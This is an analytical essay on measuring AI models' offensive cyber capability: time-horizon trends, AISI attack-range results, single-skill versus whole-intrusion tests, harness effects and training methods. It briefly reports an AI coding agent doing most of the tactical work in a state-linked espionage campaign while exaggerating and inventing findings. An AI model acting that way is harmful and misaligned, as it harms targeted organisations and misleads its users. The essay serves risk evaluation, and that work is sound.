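Most of the gap between Peters's cyber horizon of six minutes and Lyptus's of 3.2 hours, about eight months later, must come from differences between the tests. If the gap were all growth, cyber horizons would have doubled every 1.6 months, and neither series grows nearly that fast. Peters gave each model one attempt per task, and later listed both this and the human time estimates as limitations in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025).

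Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that affects every task equally cancels out. If the experts were all twice as fast, every horizon would halve, but the slope of the trend would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

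Errors that grow with task length do not cancel out of the growth rate. Stronger experts may have timed the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check. Suppose a model's horizon grows from one hour to eight in a year, but the people who timed the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the one-hour tasks. The slower group would have needed sixteen hours for the longer tasks, so by their standard the doubling time is three months rather than four. Cyber and software doubling times could differ by this much because of timing bias alone.

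### The trends in late 2026

METR published a new software series with much longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

AISI's cyber series ends in May 2026, and its tasks were already too short by then. AISI had only two cyber ranges in May, too few to calculate horizons from instead. GPT-6.2 Astra's later success on a harder range shows that cyber skill has kept rising, but it doesn't give a rate to compare with 3.6 months. Time horizons can't yet show whether the April jump began a faster cyber trend.

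METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also adds tasks beyond programming that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

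A computer can check the results of most hacking and programming tasks, such as whether an exploit works or code passes its tests, but this isn't true of many office tasks. Cyber and software horizons could therefore grow at the same rate while both grow faster than general autonomy. METR's software series is not enough to rule this out, and its tasks already include some cybersecurity.

### Time horizons in other fields

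METR's 2025 comparison across domains is a better guide to how much skills can differ. METR took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long their tasks take humans, and fitted the same kind of curve. Science questions, mathematics contests and programming had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. The study had no separate hacking benchmark, but the doubling times from AISI (4.7 months) and Lyptus (5.7 months) both fall within that two-to-six-month range.

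Time horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming or mathematics, but they were doubling about as fast. At one doubling every four months, computer use would take 21 to 27 months to reach the level the other two had already reached, which agrees with METR's estimate that it was about two years behind. Two skills can therefore grow at the same rate for years while one remains far more useful than the other.

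The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows 1.5-fold in a year, compared with eightfold for a skill that doubles every four months. Growth rates can therefore differ widely between fields, although driving is very different from the tasks language models are usually trained on.

Several of these estimates are rough. For some benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed a slope of 0.6. METR also warns that people may build benchmarks mostly in fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave out fields where progress is slow.

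A time horizon has no clear meaning in some fields. A video's length is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model to answer questions about it, and o1's success on a set of freelance programming jobs was not significantly related to the price of the job. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. A cyber series should pass the same check before anyone compares its doubling time with that of another series.

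### Hours, doublings or index points

Even with perfect data, whether one skill improves faster than another can depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose that in one year the cyber horizon grows from one hour to four, and the software horizon from eight hours to 24. The table compares the gains in hours, in doublings, and on an invented index. The index awards 3 points for a doubling in cyber and 5 for a doubling in software, because difficulty for AI rises faster with task length in software.

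| Scale | Cyber gain | Software gain | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3 | 16 | Software |
| Doublings | 2 | 1.6 | Cyber |
| Index points | 6 | 7.9 | Software |

All three rows describe the same models and the same tasks. A case for any of the scales has to come from somewhere else.

Measuring time horizons in hours makes sense if the concern is how much skilled labour an attacker could replace, since people are paid by the hour. But hours lead to strange conclusions when used to measure ability. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a software horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, the step between them was larger than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

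Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. If so, steady improvement in an AI's ability would repeatedly double its time horizon, which is a reason to measure progress in doublings. Lewis doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because doublings in human time may not be equal steps for an AI.

When fitting its time-horizon curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes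 to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This could affect the comparison with cyber. In mid-2025, Peters's series put the hacking horizon at six minutes, while the software horizon was already near two hours. If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, cyber horizons were doubling through the easy part of the scale and software horizons through a harder part. Equal doubling times would then mean that progress in cyber was slower. However, Fithian used METR's tasks, and a flat stretch in cyber might lie elsewhere on the scale or not exist.

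Index points are partly arbitrary too. As Lewis argues, the ECI's intervals depend on assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. If the curves have other shapes, the order of the models stays much the same, but the distances between them change.

### What survives a change of scale

Models rank in the same order on a single skill whichever sensible scale is used, because better performance always gets a higher number. The choice of scale also doesn't affect whether a model has crossed a threshold defined by a specific task. If a model can complete a particular 12-hour attack that its predecessor could not, that is true whether capability is measured in hours, doublings or index points. A claim that cyber has reached its danger threshold before autonomy has reached its own therefore doesn't require a common scale.

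Lags in calendar time are also the same on any scale if the leading models have already passed the level in question, as when an open-weight model matches what the best closed model could do six months earlier. Leads over the trend are less secure because they require a forecast, which depends on the scale on which the trend is assumed to be a straight line. Suppose the best horizon rises from two hours to four in a year, and then a model arrives with a horizon of 16 hours. The trend would take two more years to reach 16 hours if the horizon kept doubling each year, but six if it kept growing by two hours a year.

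Comparisons of growth rates are most reliable when both skills cover the same range of time horizons. If the cyber horizon rose from one hour to eight in twelve months, and the software horizon took eighteen months to make the same rise, cyber would be growing faster in hours, doublings or any other scale applied to both. This still assumes that an hour-long hacking task is about as difficult as an hour-long programming task.

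Claims that growth is accelerating are the least reliable. A horizon that grows by 1, 2 and 4 hours in successive years gains more hours each year, but its doubling time could be constant. Lewis suspects that the test itself caused part of the apparent acceleration in METR's software series in 2024, because models were moving from a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones that separates strong models from weaker ones more sharply. A cyber series that joins easy challenges to hard ones could appear to accelerate for the same reason.

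## Hacking skill with and without the ability to run a whole attack

AISI calculated its cyber time horizons from self-contained tasks, so they measure the length of a single hacking task that a model can complete. An intrusion combines many such tasks, and a model could be good at each one but still fail to link them into a whole attack. If that happens often, models can have cyber skill without matching autonomy even within hacking, where the two should be most closely linked. AISI has tested many of the same models on both narrow tasks and its cyber ranges, so comparing the results can help show whether this gap exists.

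### The two ranges

The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. Experts built both networks and arranged the weaknesses in each in a sequence, so a route to the end always exists. Neither range has active defenders.

The later steps of The Last Ones take longer, on average, than the earlier ones. In its paper on the two ranges, AISI estimated that an expert would need 14 hours to complete the range, though its later posts say 20. The best run in that paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%). That averages about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

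The table shows results on The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Some come from AISI alone, and others come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI's joint evaluation with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None |
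| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The true gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview on this range may therefore be smaller than the measured one.

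Cooling Tower was harder. The newest models in AISI's paper, from early 2026, averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete it, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI reports that the later version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

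Larger token budgets help a lot. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. GPT-4o, a model from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens. The operator needs more money to use the larger budget, but no extra expertise.

Progress rises with the logarithm of the token budget, though, so each further step takes more tokens than the last. If that relationship continued beyond 100 million tokens, which is a big assumption, Opus 4.6 would need a budget several hundred times larger to finish. A 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 at advertised prices, so finishing would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Extra tokens let a model both retry a difficult step and keep a long operation going, so we can't tell from the improvement whether Opus 4.6 lacked hacking skill or persistence.

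### Narrow tasks and ranges side by side

In its study of open-weight models, AISI ran both kinds of test on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model on narrow tasks | Comparable closed model on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
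| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | None: below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Both open-weight models did relatively worse on the range, where GLM-5.2 fell nearly three months further behind closed models and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell at least two months further behind. If one ability determined both results, each model should have matched the same closed model both times. But the gaps are modest, since a model can be several months ahead on one of two skills even when the skills are strongly correlated.

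The different token budgets don't seem to explain the mismatch. AISI gave models 2.5 million tokens for each narrow task, but the same closed models remained comparable when it raised the limit to 50 million and used a larger set of 96 tasks. But AISI did not optimize its setup for the open-weight models, and a poorly fitting setup may hurt performance more in a long attack than in a short task. AISI also considers the range comparison weaker evidence than the narrow one because it has so few ranges, although its other ranges gave broadly similar results.

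A small difference in hacking skill could also produce a large difference on a range. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing every step and stops at its first failure. At 95% per step, it completes 15.3 steps on average and finishes the whole attack in 19% of attempts; at 92%, it completes 10.7 steps and finishes in 7%. These averages are close to the results for Opus 4.6 (16 steps) and GLM-5.2 (11 steps). AISI would struggle to detect a three-point difference on its narrow tasks with 350 attempts per model. GLM-5.2 could therefore have been slightly worse at hacking and no worse at planning.

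The way GLM-5.2 failed does not fit this explanation very well. On average, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. A model that was slightly worse at everything would probably have fallen behind gradually, so GLM-5.2 seems to have met a particular obstacle, which could have been technical or organisational.

AISI estimates that a full-length run costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 runs for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra runs help if success depends partly on luck, but they help much less if every run fails at the same step.

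Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome in ExploitBench, on any of the benchmark's 41 browser-engine vulnerabilities. The leading US models did so on an average of 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once and averaged slightly more steps than Opus 4.6. A model can therefore run a whole attack and take over a weakly defended network without being able to build the hardest exploits.

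The weakness of open-weight models on ranges may have been temporary, since Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges.

### Irregular's single-skill and scenario tests

Irregular makes a similar comparison with two private sets of challenges. Each of its Atomic Challenges tests one skill, while CyScenarioBench requires a whole operation, including planning and recovering from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

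| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Success on whole operations more than doubled, while two of the single-skill scores had little room to rise. On the S-shaped curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index, an improvement that takes one score from 27% to 59% would take another from 85% to about 96%. Astra could therefore have improved just as much at single skills as at whole operations, so its main advance may not have been in planning.

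Irregular's harder tests support that reading. In FrontierCyber, models attack real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, so hacking skill itself had risen a great deal, but the atomic challenges were too easy to show it. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest category.

Evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, is the exception. It had plenty of room to improve but barely changed while success on whole operations doubled. This suggests that at least one hacking skill can stay nearly the same while a model gets much better at running attacks. The evidence is limited because Irregular's comparison used only 22 atomic challenges across three areas.

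High scores on single skills can also be poor predictors of success in a demanding attack. Sol scored 94% and 85% on two of the atomic areas but failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-6 Astra solved. But Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, so Sol may have lacked the hacking skill to get past them. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), Astra's successor needed as little as 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, though a setup error had given it a head start and the simulation had no security team watching.

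Open-weight models show the same split between single skills and whole operations. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model, and its competitors on 40 of Irregular's atomic challenges and ten from CyScenarioBench. Each model could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. The two best models solved 31 of the 50 challenges, but the scenario challenges remained mostly unsolved.

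The Reflection team considered whether the low scores on the scenarios came from its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, since nobody had tuned it for cybersecurity. The team thought this unlikely because the scenarios are so long and complex. But the scenarios are also considerably harder than the atomic challenges, so the low scores can't show whether length or difficulty caused the failures. Difficulty matters a lot, since most models solved nearly all of the 14 easy challenges, but none solved more than six of the 14 hard ones.

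### Finding out why a model stalls

AISI's ranges also leave unclear whether a stalled model lacked cyber skill or lost track of the plan. Both kinds of failure seem to occur. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes findings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on models attacking a simulated company network. Performance fell sharply in phases for which models had little training data, such as reverse engineering, which suggests missing skill. It also fell when the attack required managing several processes at once, which suggests poor coordination.

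To separate these causes, testers could rerun the attack with different kinds of help. They could give the model the result of the step where it stalled, such as access to the next machine, and let it continue. In other runs, they could give it an ordered list of goals without technical solutions. They could also give the difficult step to a fresh copy of the model as a narrow task, without the long history of the attack.

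The table shows what might happen with two imaginary models that both average 11 steps without help.

| Help | Model that lacks one skill | Model that loses track of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 steps | 11 steps |
| Result of the difficult step | 24 steps | 13 steps |
| Ordered list of goals | 11 steps | 24 steps |
| Difficult step alone, in a fresh session | Fails | Succeeds |

Real results would be harder to interpret. If a model lacked several skills, supplying one result would only get it to the next obstacle. A plan can also contain cyber knowledge, because choosing which machine to attack next takes some hacking expertise. Testers would need to keep the plan general and check whether supplying both kinds of help did more than supplying either one alone.

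The experiment would be cheap by the standards of safety testing. AISI estimates that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so ten runs without help and ten with each of three kinds of help would cost at most $1,840. The staff time to prepare the help would probably cost more than the runs.

These tests would still not show whether a model that loses track of an attack has the same trouble outside hacking. To find out, testers could give it a non-hacking task of similar length, such as moving a company's computers to a new network. A model that lost track of both would probably lack general autonomy. If it lost track only of the attack, the weakness would be specific to hacking.

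### Whether an attacker needs an autonomous model

A person might be able to help a stalled model continue an attack, whatever made it stall. Safety tests that count only complete, unaided attacks would miss this danger. Some thresholds also emphasize what models can do unaided. For example, OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability refers to building exploits "without human intervention".

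Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that early tests of cyber risk had an "autonomy-first bias", concentrating on whether a model could complete an entire intrusion and so obscuring progress on the steps that make attacks difficult. A model that speeds up those steps makes the whole attack faster and reduces the expertise required, even if a person directs the operation.

The argument depends on which steps take skilled people the most time. Suppose an attack requires 100 hours of specialist exploit development and 20 hours of planning and coordination. A model that does only the exploit development leaves 20 hours of human work, while one that does only the planning and coordination leaves 100. The first model is far more useful to the attacker here, even though it is less autonomous. If the hours were reversed, the second model would be more useful.

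Irregular believes specialist expertise has historically been the bottleneck. It gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which faces few expert attacks today because the experts have more valuable targets. If expert work became cheap, that company could become worth attacking.

An espionage campaign shows how people can supply what a model lacks. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent against about 30 organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the attackers built software to direct the agent and stepped in at only a few decision points. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a small number of intrusions succeeded.

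If people did the remaining 10 to 20%, the same staff could in principle cover five to ten times as many targets. In practice the gain was probably smaller, because the agent exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so people had to check them. The campaign therefore shows that a model can be dangerous before it can reliably run an attack by itself, but that unreliability limits how much labour it saves.

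The software around a model can also change results dramatically. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) on a program of about 550 lines containing nine planted flaws. The full system, which included conventional software for spotting suspicious code and a collection of handmade test inputs, found all nine. Without those handmade parts, the model could not trigger any. It pointed to the correct line of code for two of the flaws but correctly identified the type of only one.

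This jump from 0 to 9 is weaker evidence about planning than it first appears, because the added software in effect supplied the cyber skill rather than organising the work of an already skilled model. The software found most of the flaws itself, and the one discovery the researchers credited to the model duplicated something another component had already found. Riegler and colleagues also refined the system over five versions against the same nine flaws, so they don't treat the perfect score as a measure of what it could do elsewhere.

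Their method is more useful here than their score. They kept the model and the target the same and removed the help, which let them measure how much the model and the help each contributed. Evaluators could do the same with a frontier model on a cyber range by removing the planning software and leaving the hacking tools in place.

Riegler and colleagues provide stronger evidence that better organisation can improve a capable model. Their system, AgentFlow, automatically searches for better ways to organise a group of AI agents. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, one model's success rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness around it. Using an open-weight model, AgentFlow also found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. That search used 192 specialised processors for a week, but it did not need a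 leading closed model.

AISLE claimed that small models could recognise some of the flaws used to showcase Mythos Preview, but it is similarly unclear how much credit the models deserve. The objection is that AISLE had preselected the relevant code, and choosing where to look is a large part of vulnerability discovery.

Software could do some of that selection by dividing a program into pieces and asking the model about each one, but this could produce many false alarms. If a program has 10,000 functions, only one of which contains a serious flaw, and the model wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, the search would produce about 200 false alarms. Someone would then have to sort through the reports to find the real flaw, if the model flagged it at all. AISLE's result is therefore consistent with small models being useful in a discovery system, but it doesn't show that such a system would match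 Mythos Preview.

The danger from a skilled but poorly organised model depends on who is using it. A professional group can already plan an intrusion and write planning software to keep the model on track. Riegler and colleagues point out that state-backed groups and organised criminals, the main concern of policy on offensive AI, have this expertise. A novice lacks it, and may be no better than the model at noticing that an attack has gone off course. An autonomous model would therefore matter much more to novices, unless an expert publishes planning software for anyone to download.

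## Why capabilities rise together and what could raise cyber skill alone

Planning software can only organise the hacking skill a model already has. Whether a developer could add more of that skill without improving everything else depends on why capabilities rise together.

### One ability or many

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI proposed two explanations of the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability improves every skill, while in the "contingent" explanation, developers pay to improve many separate skills at once.

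Suppose a benchmark table covers ten skills. In the deep world, a developer can raise all ten by ten points with ten units of work. In the contingent world, the same work raises only one skill by ten points, so raising all ten takes 100 units. Both tables would show the same gains, so factor analysis would find the same general factor in each.

The two worlds give different results when a developer puts ten extra units into hacking alone. In the deep world, all ten skills rise by ten points and the hacking residual stays at zero. In the contingent world, hacking rises by ten points, the other skills don't change, and the residual is ten. The truth could also lie in between. If half of every gain in hacking carried over to the other skills, they would rise by five points and the residual would be five. Past scores are a poor guide to how much carries over, because developers were trying to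 improve all the skills at once.

In the deep world, a developer also could not hold back one skill, for example by building a model that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking.

AI progress has looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised systems at one language task after another.

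Burnham sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the "Claudiness" component. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers' heavy spending on practice material for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since they would probably spend less on it if any practice improved everything. But the gains from that material could still carry over widely.

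A cleaner test would be to benchmark models on an unusual task and see whether the scores still follow general capability. But Burnham points out that outsiders don't know what tasks the models were trained on, so they can't tell which ones are unusual.

### Rewards that a computer can check

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge, varied collection, which tends to improve many skills together. Post-training uses smaller and more deliberately chosen material, so developers who wanted to improve one skill would probably do it there.

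Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common post-training method. *Minerva* (2026) describes the procedure and applies it to models that help defenders analyse cyber threats. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a program scores each attempt from 0 to 1, so no human has to judge the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to do what it did in the others.

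Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below, and the model learns from these differences. If all eight fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from them.

The method therefore works poorly until a model can already succeed occasionally. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. At 5%, about a third do. A model that programs too poorly to write a working exploit even once in a thousand attempts would gain little from practising exploits, while a somewhat better programmer could improve quickly. Training aimed at hacking could therefore cause a jump in hacking skill, but only after general skill had reached a certain level.

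In principle, hacking suits this kind of training well, because checking whether someone has broken into a machine is easy even when breaking in is hard. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) uses the task of gaining full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user account, partly because a program can verify success automatically. Few tasks that require general autonomy have this advantage. Organising a conference, for example, takes months, and no program can score how well it went.

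Some parts of hacking have enough practice material to train a model, while others have little. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) says that cybersecurity datasets often lack plentiful tasks with checkable answers, so it generates its own puzzles. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a general model to reproduce known software flaws, for which tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases exist. It says no other security task has material on that scale. Checking the model's attempts still takes care, because a complex program can crash for dozens of reasons and the model should get credit only for the intended one.

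Whole attacks take much more compute and work to practise than narrow tasks. Under AISI's token limits, one attempt at The Last Ones can use as many tokens as 40 attempts at a narrow task, and someone has to build each network. This kind of training would therefore probably raise skill at narrow cyber tasks before it raised the persistence needed for an entire operation.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview's skill came from

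Claude Mythos Preview is the main test case, because its hacking ability was months ahead of the earlier cyber trend. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's cyber capabilities to its "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Anthropic has also said that it did not explicitly train these capabilities and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

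An AI researcher with no inside information conjectured that Anthropic had added hacking to the tasks used to train the model with verifiable rewards, and that this training produced most of the gain. The researcher inferred this from the pattern of scores, because larger-scale pretraining usually brings broad, modest gains, while a spike in one skill usually means that someone worked on it.

We can compare the scores using odds, the number of successes per failure. A score of 50% means odds of 1, and 75% means odds of 3. On the S-shaped curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a given gain in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the model starts. That factor is larger on benchmarks with steeper slopes. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The ExploitGym results come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*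 (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), and the rest from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The ExploitGym percentages use Epoch AI's estimate that about 584 of the 898 flaws allow an exploit.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 |
| ExploitGym (exploit development) | 2.6% | 26.9% | 14 |
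| GraphWalks (tracing links through a very long text) | 38.7% | 80.0% | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder programming tasks) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 65.4% | 82.0% | 2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 2.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 1.6 |
| OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 1.5 |

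Exploit development rose far more than programming, as the conjecture predicts, but mathematics rose even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2% on the same mathematics contest, so Anthropic was catching up in a field where its models had been weak. The gain in mathematics therefore looks more like the contingent world than the deep one, whatever explains the rise in exploit development.

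The gap between exploits and programming may also arise because an exploit usually needs several steps to work in sequence, so a modest improvement at each step can produce a large one overall. Suppose an exploit has five steps that must all succeed. A success rate of 2.6% then requires a 48% chance at each step, and 26.9% requires 77%. That improvement multiplies the odds at each step by about 3.6, almost the same as the gain in odds on SWE-bench Verified. Programming tasks have steps too, so the comparison favors Anthropic. Still, it shows that a broad gain in coding could produce a large jump in exploit success without any special training.

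ExploitBench has a similar staircase. According to Cheng and colleagues, every model tested could trigger the flaws it was given, but no model older than Claude Opus 4.6 got any further inside the browser engine's protected area. The next step is escaping that area, which only Mythos Preview did reliably. It ran code of its choice with 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did this even once with the benchmark's standard software. A model just below such a step and one just above it may differ little in underlying skill.

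A similar leap had happened earlier on the hardest of Irregular's single-skill challenges, where success rates were near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, better-chosen training data and better software around the models.

Gains in autonomy are the weakest part of Anthropic's explanation. Desktop computer use improved the least of the skills in the table. In Anthropic's survey of 18 staff, only one considered the model a full replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. The model's reported weaknesses included managing vague, week-long tasks by itself. It may have become more persistent in code, where feedback comes quickly, but its general autonomy lagged well behind its skill at exploits.

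Anthropic's capability index also began rising faster with Mythos Preview. The company attributes the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, but keeps the details secret. An advance that raised the whole index would support the general explanation. But the advances could also include better practice tasks in several fields, including hacking, so Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out the conjecture.

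Anthropic began using an early version of the model internally in February 2026, and Epoch AI found the April version much stronger at hacking than an early one. The versions probably shared the same pretraining, and if so, a good part of the lead came from later training. That fits the conjecture, but training on ordinary programming tasks in the same weeks could have had the same effect.

Part of the conjecture, that Mythos Preview was probably the first model any developer had seriously trained on hacking, looks wrong or at least overstated. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes a small team's work to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities and at testing simulated networks for weaknesses. Until then, the company had regarded Claude's cyber skill as a by-product of building a useful assistant. The team deliberately avoided advanced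 exploitation, the skill in which Mythos Preview later improved sharply. Either that skill carried over from other work, or Anthropic's practice tasks had changed by 2026.

GPT-5.5 arrived in the same month as Mythos Preview and was about three months ahead of the cyber trend. If exploits start to work once a model programs well enough, two companies with similarly capable models should see a jump at about the same time. But the timing would look the same if both companies had begun training on security tasks in the preceding months. OpenAI did begin such training in that period. In February 2026, its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called GPT‑5.3‑Codex the first model the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities".

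The conjecture also came with a forecast that, if practice material was the scarce ingredient, other groups could train existing open-weight models to the same level within a year. In November, AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable on new cyber ranges to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, so the timing was about right. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much stronger model overall than the open-weight models of April. Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in May, also expected models at Mythos Preview's level to be widely available in six to twelve months. Both sides made nearly the same forecast, so its success is not evidence for one side over the other.

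The most plausible explanation combines the two. General gains in coding probably brought the model close to writing working exploits, and some practice on security tasks may then have improved it further. The public scores are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

### Models that developers trained for security

If direct training can greatly improve hacking skill, models that received it should stand out. GPT-5.3-Codex is a useful case because OpenAI published its scores next to those of two predecessors, the general-purpose GPT-5.2 and its coding version, GPT-5.2-Codex.

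| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Odds multiplied by (5.2-Codex to 5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag hacking challenges | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 37.9% | 38.2% | 64.7% | 3.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% | 1.9 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | 74.6% | 76.0% | 81.4% | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% | 1.0 |

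The first OpenAI model trained directly to find vulnerabilities scored ten percentage points higher than its general-purpose predecessor on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. Its desktop computer use improved more than that, and its command-line work improved about as much. Direct training evidently doesn't guarantee that cyber skill will rise faster than other skills. However, OpenAI didn't say how much of this training the model received, and capture-the-flag challenges mostly reward exploiting vulnerabilities rather than finding them.

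The coding version of GPT-5.2 did no better on these challenges than the general-purpose version, although OpenAI said when it came out that its cybersecurity capabilities were stronger than those of any model the company had released.

Specialised work appears to have helped more with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that it matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, the company's leading model from two months earlier, at many cyber tasks, despite being cheaper and faster. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often with one attempt at each challenge than Opus 4.1 did with ten. But Sonnet 4.5 also had other improvements, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the security team's work.

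There is little public evidence on whether small specialised models beat much stronger general ones. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* covers only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and one kind of task. Success at gaining control of a Linux machine would not be evidence of skill at attacking a browser. *Hephaestus* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a security model built on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 as a sign that specialised models have arrived, but gives no scores for it. A small specialised model could well have a large cyber residual and still be a worse hacker than the leading general models, because its general capability is so low.

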